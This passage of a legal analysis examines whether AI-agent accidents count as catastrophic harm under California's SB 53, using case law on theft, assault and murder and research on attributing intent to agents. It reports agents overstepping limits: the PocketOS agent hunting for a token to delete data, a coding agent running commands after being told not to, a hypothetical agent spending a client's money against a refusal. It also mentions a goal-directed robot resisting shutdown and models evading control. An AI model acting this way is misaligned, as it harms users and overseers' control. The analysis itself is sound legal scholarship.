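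The intent to steal is also missing when someone believes he is entitled to the property, which lawyers call a claim of right. In *People v. Tufunga* (1999), a California Supreme Court case, a man had taken $200 from his former wife by force. She said the money was her mother's. He said he had brought it to help with a bill and took it back when he concluded that she would give it to her mother instead. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on claim of right, and the jury convicted him of robbery.

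The California Supreme Court held that his testimony was enough to put the defence before the jury. A good-faith belief that the property is one's own defeats the intent to steal, even if the belief is mistaken. The justices had doubts about letting people recover property by force, but concluded that only the Legislature could remove the defence, because it had written it into the definition of the crime. They did limit the defence to people who believe that the specific property is theirs, such as a particular $200, and excluded those who forcibly take another person's money to collect a debt.

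A misread instruction fits this defence well. Suppose a manager tells an employee that he can take home the old laptops in the store room, meaning the ones on the floor, but the employee takes the ones on the shelf, believing that the owner has given them to him. *Tufunga* concerned a belief in ownership, but the reasoning should extend to an honest belief in the owner's permission, because a person who thinks the owner has agreed is not trying to steal. The belief need not be sensible, although a jury is less likely to accept that an absurd belief was sincere.

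Theft also requires a particular kind of act. In larceny, its ordinary form, the thief must gain possession of the property and carry it away. The California Supreme Court noted in a 2008 robbery case that even the slightest movement can count as carrying property away. But gaining possession is a separate requirement, and it makes deletion hard to treat as theft.

If the man with the storage unit hauls his neighbour's boxes to the dump, knowing that they are hers and that she will never get them back, he has arguably stolen them. He took the boxes, carried them away and meant her to lose them permanently, and it doesn't matter that he gained nothing. A technician who erases a customer's database may cause an equally permanent loss, but she hasn't taken or acquired the data. If she had first copied the files to her own machine, she would have obtained something, and a prosecutor would have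 a better case.

Theft by false pretense, in which someone obtains property by deceiving its owner, is no easier to commit by accident. A salesman who repeats a false figure in good faith misleads the buyer, but he does not knowingly deceive her to get her money.

### Extortion

Extortion is obtaining property from someone who consents because of a wrongful use of force or fear. (It also covers officials who abuse their position.) The offender must intend to obtain the property by those means. A plumber who says a boiler looks dangerous may frighten a customer into paying for a new one, but he is not an extortionist if he only meant to give his honest opinion.

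A sincere belief that the victim owes the money is not a defence to extortion, though it might be one to theft. *Tufunga* recounts a 1918 decision, *People v. Beggs*, about a lawyer for a store owner who had caught someone stealing goods. The lawyer told the thief that he would have the charges dismissed for $2,000, and that otherwise the man faced seven or ten years in prison. When prosecutors charged the lawyer with extortion, he argued that he had acted in good faith to compensate his client. The court rejected the defence because people may not collect debts by force or fear.

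*Beggs* is useful for judging people who do harm in order to finish a job. A collections clerk told to recover an unpaid bill might threaten to publish the customer's medical records. Even if he wants nothing for himself and the customer owes the money, he has still set out to obtain it by a wrongful threat. Of the four crimes, extortion is the least likely to happen through a mistake of fact, since a person rarely makes such a threat without realizing it. An employee who misreads an order as permission to make such a threat probably has no defence either, because his employer had no right to permit it.

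### Murder

Murder is an unlawful killing with "malice aforethought". Malice is express when the killer intends to kill, and implied when he knows that his conduct endangers life and consciously disregards that danger. Neither kind requires ill will or planning.

The Central California Appellate Program's summary *People v. Knoller* (2007) describes a woman who took her large, vicious dog into the hallway of her apartment building, where it killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, but the trial judge granted her a new trial. An appeal court reversed that order, reasoning that her awareness of a risk of serious injury could be enough for malice. The California Supreme Court disagreed and reaffirmed its older test, which required her to know that she was endangering someone's life.

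In 2012, the California Supreme Court divided implied malice into a physical and a mental component. The natural consequences of the act must be dangerous to life, and the person must know of that danger and consciously disregard it. Pointing a gun at someone can meet both requirements, even if the person holding it never decides to fire. In an earlier case, the court approved leaving it to the jury to decide whether a defendant who had brandished a firearm had acted with implied malice.

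A killer can therefore be guilty of murder even if he hoped that nobody would die. In everyday speech, people might call such a death an accident because he did not intend it. But if he never realized that his conduct endangered anyone's life, he lacked implied malice, even if the danger was obvious to everyone else.

Felony murder is the exception, because a killing in the course of certain serious crimes, including robbery, counts as murder without proof of malice. Anderson was convicted of murder under this rule after running over a woman he said he had tried to avoid. The trial court instructed the jury that felony murder could be "unintentional, accidental or negligent". The rule still requires some deliberate wrongdoing, because the killer must have been committing the other crime. It would not apply to a technician who made a fatal error while doing her ordinary work.

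### Assault

California has defined assault in essentially the same way since 1850, as an unlawful attempt, by someone with the present ability, to commit a violent injury on another person. The state's highest court has held that the attacker doesn't have to be trying to hurt somebody, although the word "attempt" suggests otherwise.

In the California Supreme Court case *People v. Williams* (2001), Lebarron Williams had loaded a shotgun and fired what he called a warning shot into the wheel well of Gregory King's pickup truck. He said he could see King crouching about a foot and a half from the wheel well. The pellets missed King. Williams said he had not noticed King's two sons until after he fired, although King testified that they were getting into the truck. The jury convicted Williams of assaulting King but could not agree on the charges involving the sons.

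In People v. Williams, the California Supreme Court upheld the rule that assault requires no intent to injure. The attacker must act intentionally, and he must know facts from which a reasonable person would realize that the act would directly, naturally and probably result in physical force against someone. He need not realize this himself, so a defendant who thinks he will miss is still guilty if a reasonable person who knew the same facts would realize that he would probably hit someone. But the jury may not convict him based on facts that he "did not know but should have known". This limit explains the split among the charges, because Williams admitted knowing where King was but denied knowing that King's sons were near the truck.

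Nine years later, in *People v. Wyatt* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a father who said he had only been playing. Reginald Wyatt had wrestled with his 14-month-old son, striking him with his fist, forearm, knee and elbow. The boy died of internal injuries. The trial judge acquitted Wyatt of murder, but the jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter and assault causing a child's death, which carried a sentence of 25 years to life.

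An appeal court threw out the assault conviction because it found no evidence that Wyatt knew he was wrestling far too hard. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision. Wyatt knew that he was hitting a small child repeatedly, and a reasonable person would have realized what that amount of force was likely to do, whether or not Wyatt did.

These cases support the view that, of the listed crimes, assault is the easiest to commit through carelessness. In *People v. Wright* (2002), a man had driven his pickup close to people he was in dispute with, and claimed that he meant only to frighten them. The California Court of Appeal considered *Williams* wrong, partly because it dated the definition of assault to 1872. The Legislature had first enacted that definition in 1850, and earlier decisions on the 1850 text had required an intent to injure. *Williams* was binding, however, so the court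 upheld the man's convictions, disapprovingly calling his crime "negligent assault".

The majority in *Williams* denied that it had adopted a negligence standard. It wrote that "mere recklessness or criminal negligence" was still not enough for assault, and explained in a footnote that it was using "recklessness" in an older sense, to mean criminal negligence. Justice Joyce Kennard disagreed in dissent, arguing that criminal negligence, like the majority's standard, requires a person to know the facts that make her conduct dangerous, and that recklessness requires awareness of the danger as well. If she was right, the majority's standard for assault was no higher than criminal negligence and lower than modern recklessness.

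Whether a careless act counts as assault under *Williams* depends on what the person knows. Suppose a warehouse worker pushes a stack of crates off a high ledge. If he knows that people are standing directly below but feels sure the crates will miss them, he may well be guilty of assault, because he has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from what he knows. If he pushes the crates without checking whether anyone is below, he may be just as careless, but he doesn't know that people are there, as *Williams* requires.

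So the claim holds only for people who know the relevant facts and misjudge the risk. Assault is easier to prove against them than murder, because murder by implied malice requires an awareness of the danger to life. But a technician who mistakes a live system for a test copy is like the worker who didn't look. She was careless in not finding out which it was, and under *Williams* that carelessness isn't enough to convict her of assault.

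Assault is also limited to physical force against a person. Williams's shot damaged only a truck, but it was an assault because he fired so close to the man crouching behind it. If nobody had been near the truck, destroying it would not have been assault. A technician who destroys a company's records does not commit assault either, whatever her state of mind and however much the records were worth.

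### Crimes that are missing from the list

SB 53 leaves out manslaughter, the homicide offence best suited to fatal accidents. Involuntary manslaughter includes killing someone through a lawful act done with criminal negligence, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 510. Excusable Homicide* (2025). Murder requires more than criminal negligence.

A person who causes dozens of deaths through gross negligence, but without knowing that they were endangering life, has not committed murder. In *People v. Valdez* (2002), a mother kept leaving her baby with her fiancé after a series of suspicious injuries, until he killed the child. She was guilty of felony child endangerment if a reasonable person in her position would have been aware of the risk, whether or not she was. The California Supreme Court quoted a Senate analysis explaining that a murder charge would be difficult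 in such cases because the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant herself knew she was endangering the child's life.

Assault fills part of this gap, as it did in *Wyatt*, where the judge had acquitted the father of murder. But it applies only if the person used force against the victims and knew the facts that made the force dangerous. An engineer who misreads a gauge and lets a dam overflow may kill many people without meeting the second condition.

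The omissions are larger for property crimes. Section 594 of the Penal Code, the vandalism law, covers maliciously damaging or destroying someone else's property. Section 502, the state's computer crime law, covers, among other things, knowingly accessing a computer system and deleting data without permission. These are the obvious charges against someone who deliberately wipes a company's servers, and neither is on SB 53's list. The two property crimes on the list, theft and extortion, both involve obtaining property.

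A saboteur who breaks into the hosting company's network and erases every customer system out of spite, at a cost of $2 billion, has plainly broken the law, but it is hard to say that he has committed murder, assault, extortion or theft. If he had demanded payment to stop, and received it, he would have committed extortion. If he had copied the data before erasing it, a theft charge would at least be arguable. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to argue that destroying property is a way of taking it, which is a considerable stretch because theft usually requires the thief to gain possession.

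If deliberate deletion is not one of the listed crimes, accidental deletion can hardly be one, which settles much of the question about accidental deletions under the crime-analogy clause. A human who erased PocketOS's database in the agent's place would not have committed a listed crime, whatever they knew, so the long dispute over what the agent had "known" makes no difference under this clause. SB 53 might still cover a deletion through its separate cyberattack clause.

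### A hospital shutdown

In a hypothetical case, a technician shuts down a hospital server that controls infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. The pumps stop, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries, but none die.

In the first version, she believes the server is no longer in use because the hospital's inventory lists it as retired. This mistake of fact means she doesn't know that any patient depends on the server, so she lacks the knowledge that assault requires. If the server was also showing an alert about active pumps and she didn't bother to read it, she may have been criminally negligent, but under *Williams*, a jury still can't treat her as knowing what she would have learned from it. If patients had died, the natural charge would be involuntary manslaughter, not murder.

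In the second version, she misreads an order. Her manager writes "take the pump server down tonight", meaning the spare. She takes him to mean the main server, which she knows is running. The answer now depends on what else she believes. If she assumes that nurses have moved the patients to other pumps, she is missing the crucial fact, as in the first version.

She may instead know that the patients are still connected but assume that the hospital has accepted the interruption. She would then understand the danger but be mistaken about her orders. That mistake would help her against a charge of theft, because an owner can give his property away. It would help much less if patients were hurt, because a manager cannot consent to injuries on their behalf.

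In the third version, she understands the order correctly. She knows that 60 patients depend on the main server and that she isn't allowed to touch it, but she shuts it down because she can't finish an upgrade before midnight without restarting it. Her knowledge would satisfy *Williams* even if she didn't expect anyone to be harmed.

Physical force is hard to establish here because a pump that stops withholds a drug from the patient, and withholding something is not obviously a use of force. The case for assault would be stronger if the shutdown made the pumps push a large dose into the patients' veins. A person can assault someone with a machine, as the driver in *Wright* did with his truck, but the machine must be likely to apply force to the victim. On these facts, even the technician who knew everything may not have committed assault, and without a death she has not committed murder.

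In the third version, the technician may have committed murder if one of the 60 patients dies. Cutting off vital drugs is dangerous to life. If she knew that and consciously disregarded it, she had implied malice and the death is murder, even if her goal was to finish the upgrade. If she expected pain or lasting injury but did not realize that anyone could die, she did not have implied malice under *Knoller*. The same decision, made with the same knowledge, might therefore be murder if one patient dies but none of the four listed crimes if all 60 survive with terrible injuries.

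### A payment of $1.2 billion

In a second invented case, a payments clerk at a firm that holds funds during company takeovers has until five o'clock to send $1.2 billion to a seller. He miscopies one digit of the account number, and the money goes to a stranger.

A clerk who mistakenly sends a seller's payment to a stranger does not commit theft, because he meant the seller to have the money and did not intend to deprive anyone of it. This is true even if he skipped the usual check on the account number, the stranger has moved the money beyond recovery, and the loss is large. The firm may still dismiss him, and its client may sue.

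At half past four he notices the error. His bank tells him it cannot try to recall the payment until morning. To complete the purchase on time, he takes another $1.2 billion from funds the firm holds for another client and sends it to the seller. He knows this client has not agreed. He plans to replace the money when the first payment comes back.

The second transfer is very probably theft, even though the employee keeps none of the money. His wish to finish the task his employer gave him is only his motive. Anderson also had a sympathetic motive, since he said he wanted to visit his wife and children, but he still intended to steal a car.

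The clerk's plan to replace the money gives him a better argument, because ordinary larceny normally requires an intent to deprive the owner permanently. But the jury instruction in *Anderson* also allowed for an intent to deprive the owner of the major part of the property's value or enjoyment, which might cover money he has irrevocably paid to somebody else. The client had also entrusted the funds to the firm, and California treats embezzlement, the fraudulent misuse of entrusted property, as a form of theft. Intending to return the property is no defence to embezzlement. In a dissent that *Tufunga* quotes, Justice Stanley Mosk gave the similar example of an employee who takes money from the company cashbox because he believes he is owed it.

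Suppose instead that the clerk's manager had written, "If you're short, use the Harlow account", meaning a reserve that belonged to the firm, and the clerk drew $1.2 billion from a client's account with the same name. This time he meant to take the money from that account, though he had no right to it. But he would have a defence if he honestly believed that the message allowed him to use the account, because he would then have had no intent to steal.

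## Whose state of mind the comparison with a human supplies

Suppose the payments firm replaces its clerk with an AI agent, and the agent sends $1.2 billion of another client's money to the seller. Under the crime-analogy clause, the transfer counts if it would have been theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't specify what that human knew or wanted. She could be a thief, or an honest employee who had misread a message about the Harlow account.

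A court could fill this gap in at least three ways. It could ignore mental state and compare only outward acts, which would cover accidents (the conduct-only reading). It could imagine a person doing what the agent did, with the same information and instructions, and infer that person's mental state (the imagined-human reading). Or it could look for something in the agent itself that functions as intent or knowledge (the functional reading).

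The choice matters for accidents that move property or injure people. It makes little difference to deletions, which hardly fit any of the four listed crimes.

### Comparing only what the agent did

The conduct-only reading rests on three premises. First, "conduct" in ordinary English means what somebody does, and SB 53 doesn't give the word a wider meaning. Second, an AI model has no mental states, or at least none that a court could establish. Third, the Legislature must have expected the clause to apply to some real behaviour by models.

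If all of this is right, the comparison covers only the outward part of the crime, which lawyers call the actus reus. For murder, that is an act that kills someone, and for theft it is roughly taking someone's property without consent. An agent that paid out a client's money because it miscopied one digit would then satisfy the clause just as an agent that took the money knowingly would.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) defends something similar as a policy. It argues that developers should have to design agents that obey the law, and it uses the example of the offence of making a false written statement to obtain property. An agent can make such a statement even if it can't know that it is false, and the paper argues that public policy should focus more on the false statement than on the agent's moral guilt. It suggests calling such behaviour "deceptive business practice*", with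 an asterisk to distinguish it from the crime that humans commit.

Under SB 53, the conduct must be such that it "would constitute the crime of" murder, assault, extortion or theft. An outward act alone is not enough. According to Justia's *CA Penal Code § 20* (2021), every crime in California requires a union of act and intent, or criminal negligence.

The difficulty is worst for murder. A poisoner and a careful driver who hits a child running into the road have both killed someone, and malice separates the murder from the death the law excuses. Without a malice requirement, every death a model directly caused could count as murder, and the Legislature would have had no reason to list murder but leave out manslaughter, since the killer's state of mind is usually the only difference between them. Theft has the same problem, because a thief and a traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase both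 take somebody else's bag.

A defender of the conduct-only reading would reply that if the clause required a mental state, a machine without one could never satisfy it, and the Legislature would have written words with no effect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes a related point about law in general: if nobody is willing to identify intent in an algorithm, some laws become unenforceable. The reply is a good answer to the view that no model could ever meet the clause, but it doesn't show that mental state is irrelevant, because the clause compares the model with a human, and humans have mental states.

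New York's first attempt at similar wording supports the same reading. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, as reproduced by the AI policy blogger Zvi, counted conduct that, in a human, would be a crime that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". One reader commented that the clause was meant to defeat the argument that an AI can't be liable for a crime because it has no mental state. That may well have been the purpose, but the drafters chose which crimes to cover by the mental state each one requires, which would be odd if they thought mental state was irrelevant to the comparison. This is modest evidence about California, because California never had that wording and New York has since replaced it.

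O'Keefe et al. also offer a narrower test that would exclude the careful driver. An agent would commit the crime only if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harm. This test is close to California's rule for assault, but too weak for murder and theft, which depend on what the offender actually knew or intended.

### Imagining a person in the agent's place

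On the imagined-human reading, the clause replaces the agent with a person but keeps the conduct and circumstances the same. The imagined person has the same instructions and access as the agent and has read the same files. Courts can't observe a person's thoughts, so they infer them from the person's conduct and circumstances, and a court could do the same for an imagined person.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, stress that such inferences are ordinary. Criminal courts usually infer intent from circumstantial evidence. They also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's mental state to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

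Suppose the payments agent had a message that read "If you're short, use the Harlow account", and could see two accounts with that name. A person who then drew on the client's account would seem to have misunderstood. If the message were instead an email in which the client refused to lend any money, a person who read it and made the same transfer would look like a thief. The same transfer can therefore support different conclusions about a person's state of mind, depending on the circumstances.

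The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill, sets out this comparison. It would make developers liable for certain injuries that their AI systems cause. Where a tort (a civil wrong) depends on a mental state, the court would presume that the system had that state if a human who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could present evidence against the presumption, but could not argue as a defense that AI systems cannot have mental states.

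The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) contained the same presumption but covered only very large models and some versions derived from them. A House committee recommended holding it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). State senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the 2025 proposal in the Senate, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". By "accidental" she meant harm that the user never intended, so an agent can cause accidental harm even if a person who behaved the same way would look like a criminal.

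SB 53 contains no such presumption, but its shorter phrase can still call for imagining a person's thoughts. One could argue that California's Legislature would have written a presumption if it had wanted courts to do this. That argument is weak because the Rhode Island bills need detailed rules of proof for the lawsuits people would bring under them, while SB 53 uses the comparison to sort risks and incidents.

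The main objection to this reading is that agents don't make errors the way people do. A person who acknowledged the order "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands would seem defiant, but when a coding agent did so, a Cursor employee blamed a software bug.

The payments agent could fail just as strangely. It might have the seller's account number at the top of its instructions but use a number from a worked example in the bank's manual, which happens to belong to a real customer. If a clerk ignored the number in front of her and paid $1.2 billion into a stranger's account, the police would suspect that she knew the account's owner. The agent may only have copied the wrong number. Inferring an intent to steal from such a payment works well for people but could therefore be a mistake for the agent.

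One remedy is to give the imagined person the agent's weaknesses. O'Keefe et al., for example, give their reasonable person the agent's "cognitive capabilities". But a clerk who is prone to confusing a payment instruction with an example in a manual hardly resembles a human clerk, and if a court gives her enough of the agent's traits, it is asking about the agent instead of a person.

The agent's strengths cause a similar problem. An agent might read 3,000 pages of contracts in a few minutes, including one line that prohibits transfers out of a client's account. A person would know about the restriction after a week with the same pages, but not after a few minutes. The phrase "the same information" doesn't specify how much reading time a court should assume the person had.

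In written testimony for TechNet, a technology industry group, Gilrein (2026) raised a related complaint about the 2026 Rhode Island bill. He argued that no established human standard of care exists for judging an AI system's outputs across all its possible uses. He also objected to the bill's defence for a "capabilities failure", meaning that the system fell short of the performance its user intended or could reasonably expect. He thought courts would struggle to separate such failures from wrongdoing.

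He has a point, because the defence works only if the same conduct would not have been a tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind". A developer whose agent paid the account in the manual would face the same comparison that made the agent look guilty, and would have to show that a sane adult who made that payment would not have committed a tort or a crime.

The objection is a reason to draw the inference carefully, but not to reject the reading. SB 53 refers to "a human" without specifying a competent one, and people sometimes make bizarre mistakes. A court can also consider all the circumstances, which might include the fact that this model picks up the wrong number once in every few thousand payments. Anyone who knew that would have little reason to suspect theft. The error rate is strictly a fact about the model, though, so a developer who cited it would be relying partly on the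 functional reading.

### Looking for intent in the agent

The functional reading defines a mental state partly by what it does. O'Keefe et al. suggest that an intention is, at least in large part, a plan or disposition to take actions that further some end and avoid actions that would frustrate it. They also suggest a possible rule that an AI "knows" whatever information someone put into it while it was running. A court would identify these states in the agent, attribute them and its outward act to the imagined human, and ask whether the combination is a listed crime.

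New York's Penal Law offers some textual support, because it defines "conduct" as an act or omission "and its accompanying mental state". That definition applies to the Penal Law and not the RAISE Act, but a New York lawyer could reasonably argue that "the conduct" in the RAISE Act includes whatever internal state accompanied the agent's act.

This reading needs a definition of intent that works for software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on what would make an agent choose differently. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

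In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose Bob values the insurance money at 10, setting the fire at −2, and doing nothing at 0. Burning down the garage is then worth 8 to him overall.

- **The insurance money:** Guarantee that Bob receives it even if he does nothing. Doing nothing is now worth 10, so he leaves the garage alone. He intended to get the money.
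- **Alice's car:** Guarantee that something destroys it even if Bob does nothing. Doing nothing is still worth 0, so he still sets the fire. He did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

Ward and colleagues express this test mathematically with a structural causal influence model. The model is a diagram whose arrows show how an agent's decision and chance events affect each other and the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out for the agent. An agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. In the example of Alice's car, there is a path from the decision to the outcome but none from the outcome to utility.

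When an agent acts for several reasons, guaranteeing just one of the outcomes it wants may not change its choice. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep her money if giving brought her only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. Under this definition, Alice intends all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

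The diagram represents the agent's own beliefs, so a mistake can remove intent. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death.

The definition also covers the steps an agent takes towards its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and even to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip either step if the result were certain without it.

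The payments agent shows where this definition is too narrow. When the agent miscopies a digit, it does not intend to pay a stranger, because it believes the money is going to the seller. When it knowingly uses another client's money, it intends the transfer, which is its means of paying the seller on time, but it does not intend the client's loss. It would make the transfer even if the client were certain to lose the money anyway, because waiting would still leave the seller unpaid. In this respect the client's loss is like the damage to Alice's car, and the definition could exclude harmful goal pursuit, the kind of accident most like a crime, by treating the harm as a side effect.

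Ashton (2021) points out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that criminal law often covers such side effects. Oblique intent means, roughly, that a person foresees a result as practically certain and goes ahead, even though it isn't what they want. Ashton's formal definition doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function, which is a practical advantage because nobody can write down that function for an agent built on a language model. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton also argues that when the law decides questions of intent, it should be as neutral as possible about how an AI works.

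Murder by implied malice would still be difficult to establish. An agent that writes "patients may die" in its reasoning and carries on has at least a functional equivalent of knowing the danger. But no formal definition of intent will settle the legal question of whether it "consciously" disregarded that danger.

### What behaviour can prove

Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour alone, which researchers can test by changing an agent's situation and watching whether it adapts. This definition matches the belief-based one if the agent adapts only to gain utility and is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it still picks the best action when circumstances change. Agents that cause accidents are often far from optimal. An agent that mistakes a live server for a test copy may fail to respond to a changed label only because it overlooked the label. The behavioural test is therefore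 least reliable for the events that SB 53's definition leaves in doubt.

For a similar reason, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending something". Its method calculates probabilities from the agent's behaviour without modelling what the agent believes.

Gervais and Nay are more confident and ran an experiment to support their view. They asked an agent to build a working server program that checked users' credentials, then sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. They varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials. The agent almost never just retried a failed command. It changed its approach, often referring to its earlier failures, and never swapped the goal for an easier one, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when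 all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs were useless and it had to start again with a new design.

Courts treat this kind of persistence as a sign of purpose in people, and Gervais and Nay argue that it can support the same conclusion about agents. Their evidence is fairly good for purpose toward the assigned task. But building the server harmed nobody, so the trials could not show whether the agent would have recognized a harm and gone ahead. The PocketOS agent also persisted, searching for a token that would let it delete the volume. Its search shows that it was trying to fix the credential mismatch, but not that it knew customers' data was at risk.

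Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called Operational Agency that treats an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for a culpable mental state, much as courts attribute intent to corporations. This proxy has the same limitation, because an agent can pursue a goal without representing the harm it will do along the way.

Some agents may not qualify at all. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who moves during a convulsion or while asleep has not acted voluntarily. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* considers whether agents that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without a model of what those actions cause, behave in a comparable way and so perhaps can't act intentionally. It concludes that they have a kind of intentionality, like fast and unreflective human thought. The comparison with sleepwalking is weaker for agents that write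 out a plan and predict its effects before they act.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and they would avoid looking for intent in machines. If liability depended on intent, a company might escape it by using software instead of an employee.

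They propose that, where necessary, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a human would be liable only if they acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should have to act reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why courts consider a defendant's state of mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made threats online had some understanding of their threatening effect. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might stop people from saying things they have a right to say. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would treat the chatbot as a defective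 product rather than compare it to a reckless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care.

If a court applying SB 53 presumed that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, many honest mistakes would count as catastrophic harm. For example, a loss is foreseeable when an agent sends $1.2 billion to an unchecked account number, so the court would presume that the agent intended it. The presumption would also erase most of the difference between murder and manslaughter, which is the main weakness of the conduct-only reading.

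Their reasonableness standard fits SB 53 even less well, because it concerns the care people took, while the crime-analogy clause concerns the model's conduct. A developer that took every precaution would still have to report an incident that met the definition.

Ayres and Balkin were writing about who should pay for harm, before SB 53 existed, but their point about liberty partly carries over. Nobody goes to prison because a model's conduct meets the clause, so a court has less reason to insist on strict proof of what the agent "knew". In SB 53, however, the mental states in the listed crimes also limit which events a developer must assess and report.

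Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI can't have intentions because it has no mind. They argue that this view underestimates how often the law already attributes intent without examining anyone's actual mental state. The two pairs disagree less than that label suggests, since Ayres and Balkin also want courts to attribute intentions to programs, and both pairs hold people and companies responsible. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh several factors about an agent's behaviour before treating it as intentional, while Ayres and Balkin would rely on a presumption.

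### Applying the readings to the three kinds of accident

The table shows how each reading applies to an error by the payments agent, assuming that paying a client's money to someone else meets every element of theft except the required state of mind.

| Accident | Conduct-only reading | Imagined-human reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: the agent miscopies the account number | Counts | Does not count, unless the error would look deliberate in a person | Does not count |
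| Misread instruction: the agent takes the client's Harlow account for the firm's reserve | Counts | Does not count if a person could honestly have read the message that way | Does not count if the agent represented the transfer as permitted |
| Harmful goal pursuit: the agent uses a client's money, despite a refusal, to meet the deadline | Counts | Very probably counts | Counts if the agent represented the refusal and the loss, and foreseen side effects are enough |

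Misreading an instruction is a weaker excuse when people die. An agent that shut down the hospital's pump server might have represented the step as authorized, but that would do little to excuse the shutdown if the agent also represented that patients could die.

The wording best supports the imagined-human reading. The clause replaces the actor with a human, whose conduct must then "constitute the crime", and that requires every element of the crime, including the mental state. The natural place to look for that mental state is in the imagined human. This reading also gives a purpose to the Legislature's choice of murder over manslaughter, and a court could apply it without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

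The case against the conduct-only reading is strong. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally could help a court interpret an ambiguous word, but it is a weak basis for treating deaths caused without fault as murders. The functional reading is much easier to defend. The clause does not mention a model's goals or knowledge, but the word "conduct" may be broad enough to include them. A court asking what a person in the agent's position would have been thinking would also read the agent's logs.

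The choice between these readings matters most when an agent makes an error that would look deliberate in a person and no log shows why, as with the account number in the bank's manual. That payment might count as theft under the imagined-human reading, but probably not under the functional one. The developer is the party most likely to have test results showing that its model makes such errors. It also decides first whether to report the incident, and it has an interest in choosing the reading under which it doesn't have to.

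## Whether an accident can be a cyberattack or an evasion of control

Two parts of SB 53's definition do not depend on whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it. One covers unsupervised cyberattacks by a frontier model. The other covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", whether or not anyone was supervising it. If either part covers unintentional errors, it could include accidents that the crime-analogy clause leaves out, such as the hosting company's billion-dollar deletion.

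The Legislature defined neither phrase. Section 22757.11, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines "affiliate", "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not "cyberattack", "evading" or "control". The list of critical safety incidents uses a similar phrase, "loss of control", also without defining it. A court would have to start from the ordinary meaning of these words and their place in the act.

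### Whether a cyberattack needs a purpose

In ordinary English, an attack is deliberate. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, the company's chief executive said publicly that it was not a cyberattack. Nobody had been trying to cause the disruption. One definition in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also refers to purpose. It covers attacks made to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control a computing environment, or to steal controlled information.

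Courts often interpret an unclear word by looking at the words around it. In SB 53, "cyberattack" appears in the same sentence as murder, assault, extortion and theft, and nobody commits any of those purely by accident. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that "malicious entities, including state-sponsored actors" could use AI to attack people, organizations and power grids. But in the same paragraph the committee noted that AI can find and exploit weaknesses autonomously, so the committee may not have been thinking only of attacks by malicious people.

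The structure of the sentence supports the opposite view. The model's conduct must be "either a cyberattack or, if the conduct had been committed by a human", one of the four crimes. The reference to a human appears only in the second half. The Legislature evidently knew how to include criminal law's mental states, and one could infer that it chose not to do so for cyberattacks. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had analysed a draft that separated cyberattacks from crimes more clearly. The draft listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as one dangerous capability and the capacity to commit certain crimes as another.

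That inference goes too far. Murder, assault, extortion and theft are crimes that people commit, so the clause can apply them to a model only by treating its conduct as a person's. People already speak of automated programs carrying out cyberattacks, so that word needs no such comparison. The structure shows that a cyberattack doesn't have to match a crime, but not that one can happen when no person or program was trying to get into a system or disrupt it.

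However, the purpose need not be a human's. If it had to be, the clause would cover a criminal who launches an agent and walks away, but not attacks that an agent begins by itself. The Legislature seems to have been worried about those too, since it wrote "no meaningful human oversight". An attacker also does not have to want to hurt anyone. A spy who breaks into a laboratory's network to copy its research commits a cyberattack, even though he hopes the laboratory will carry on as normal.

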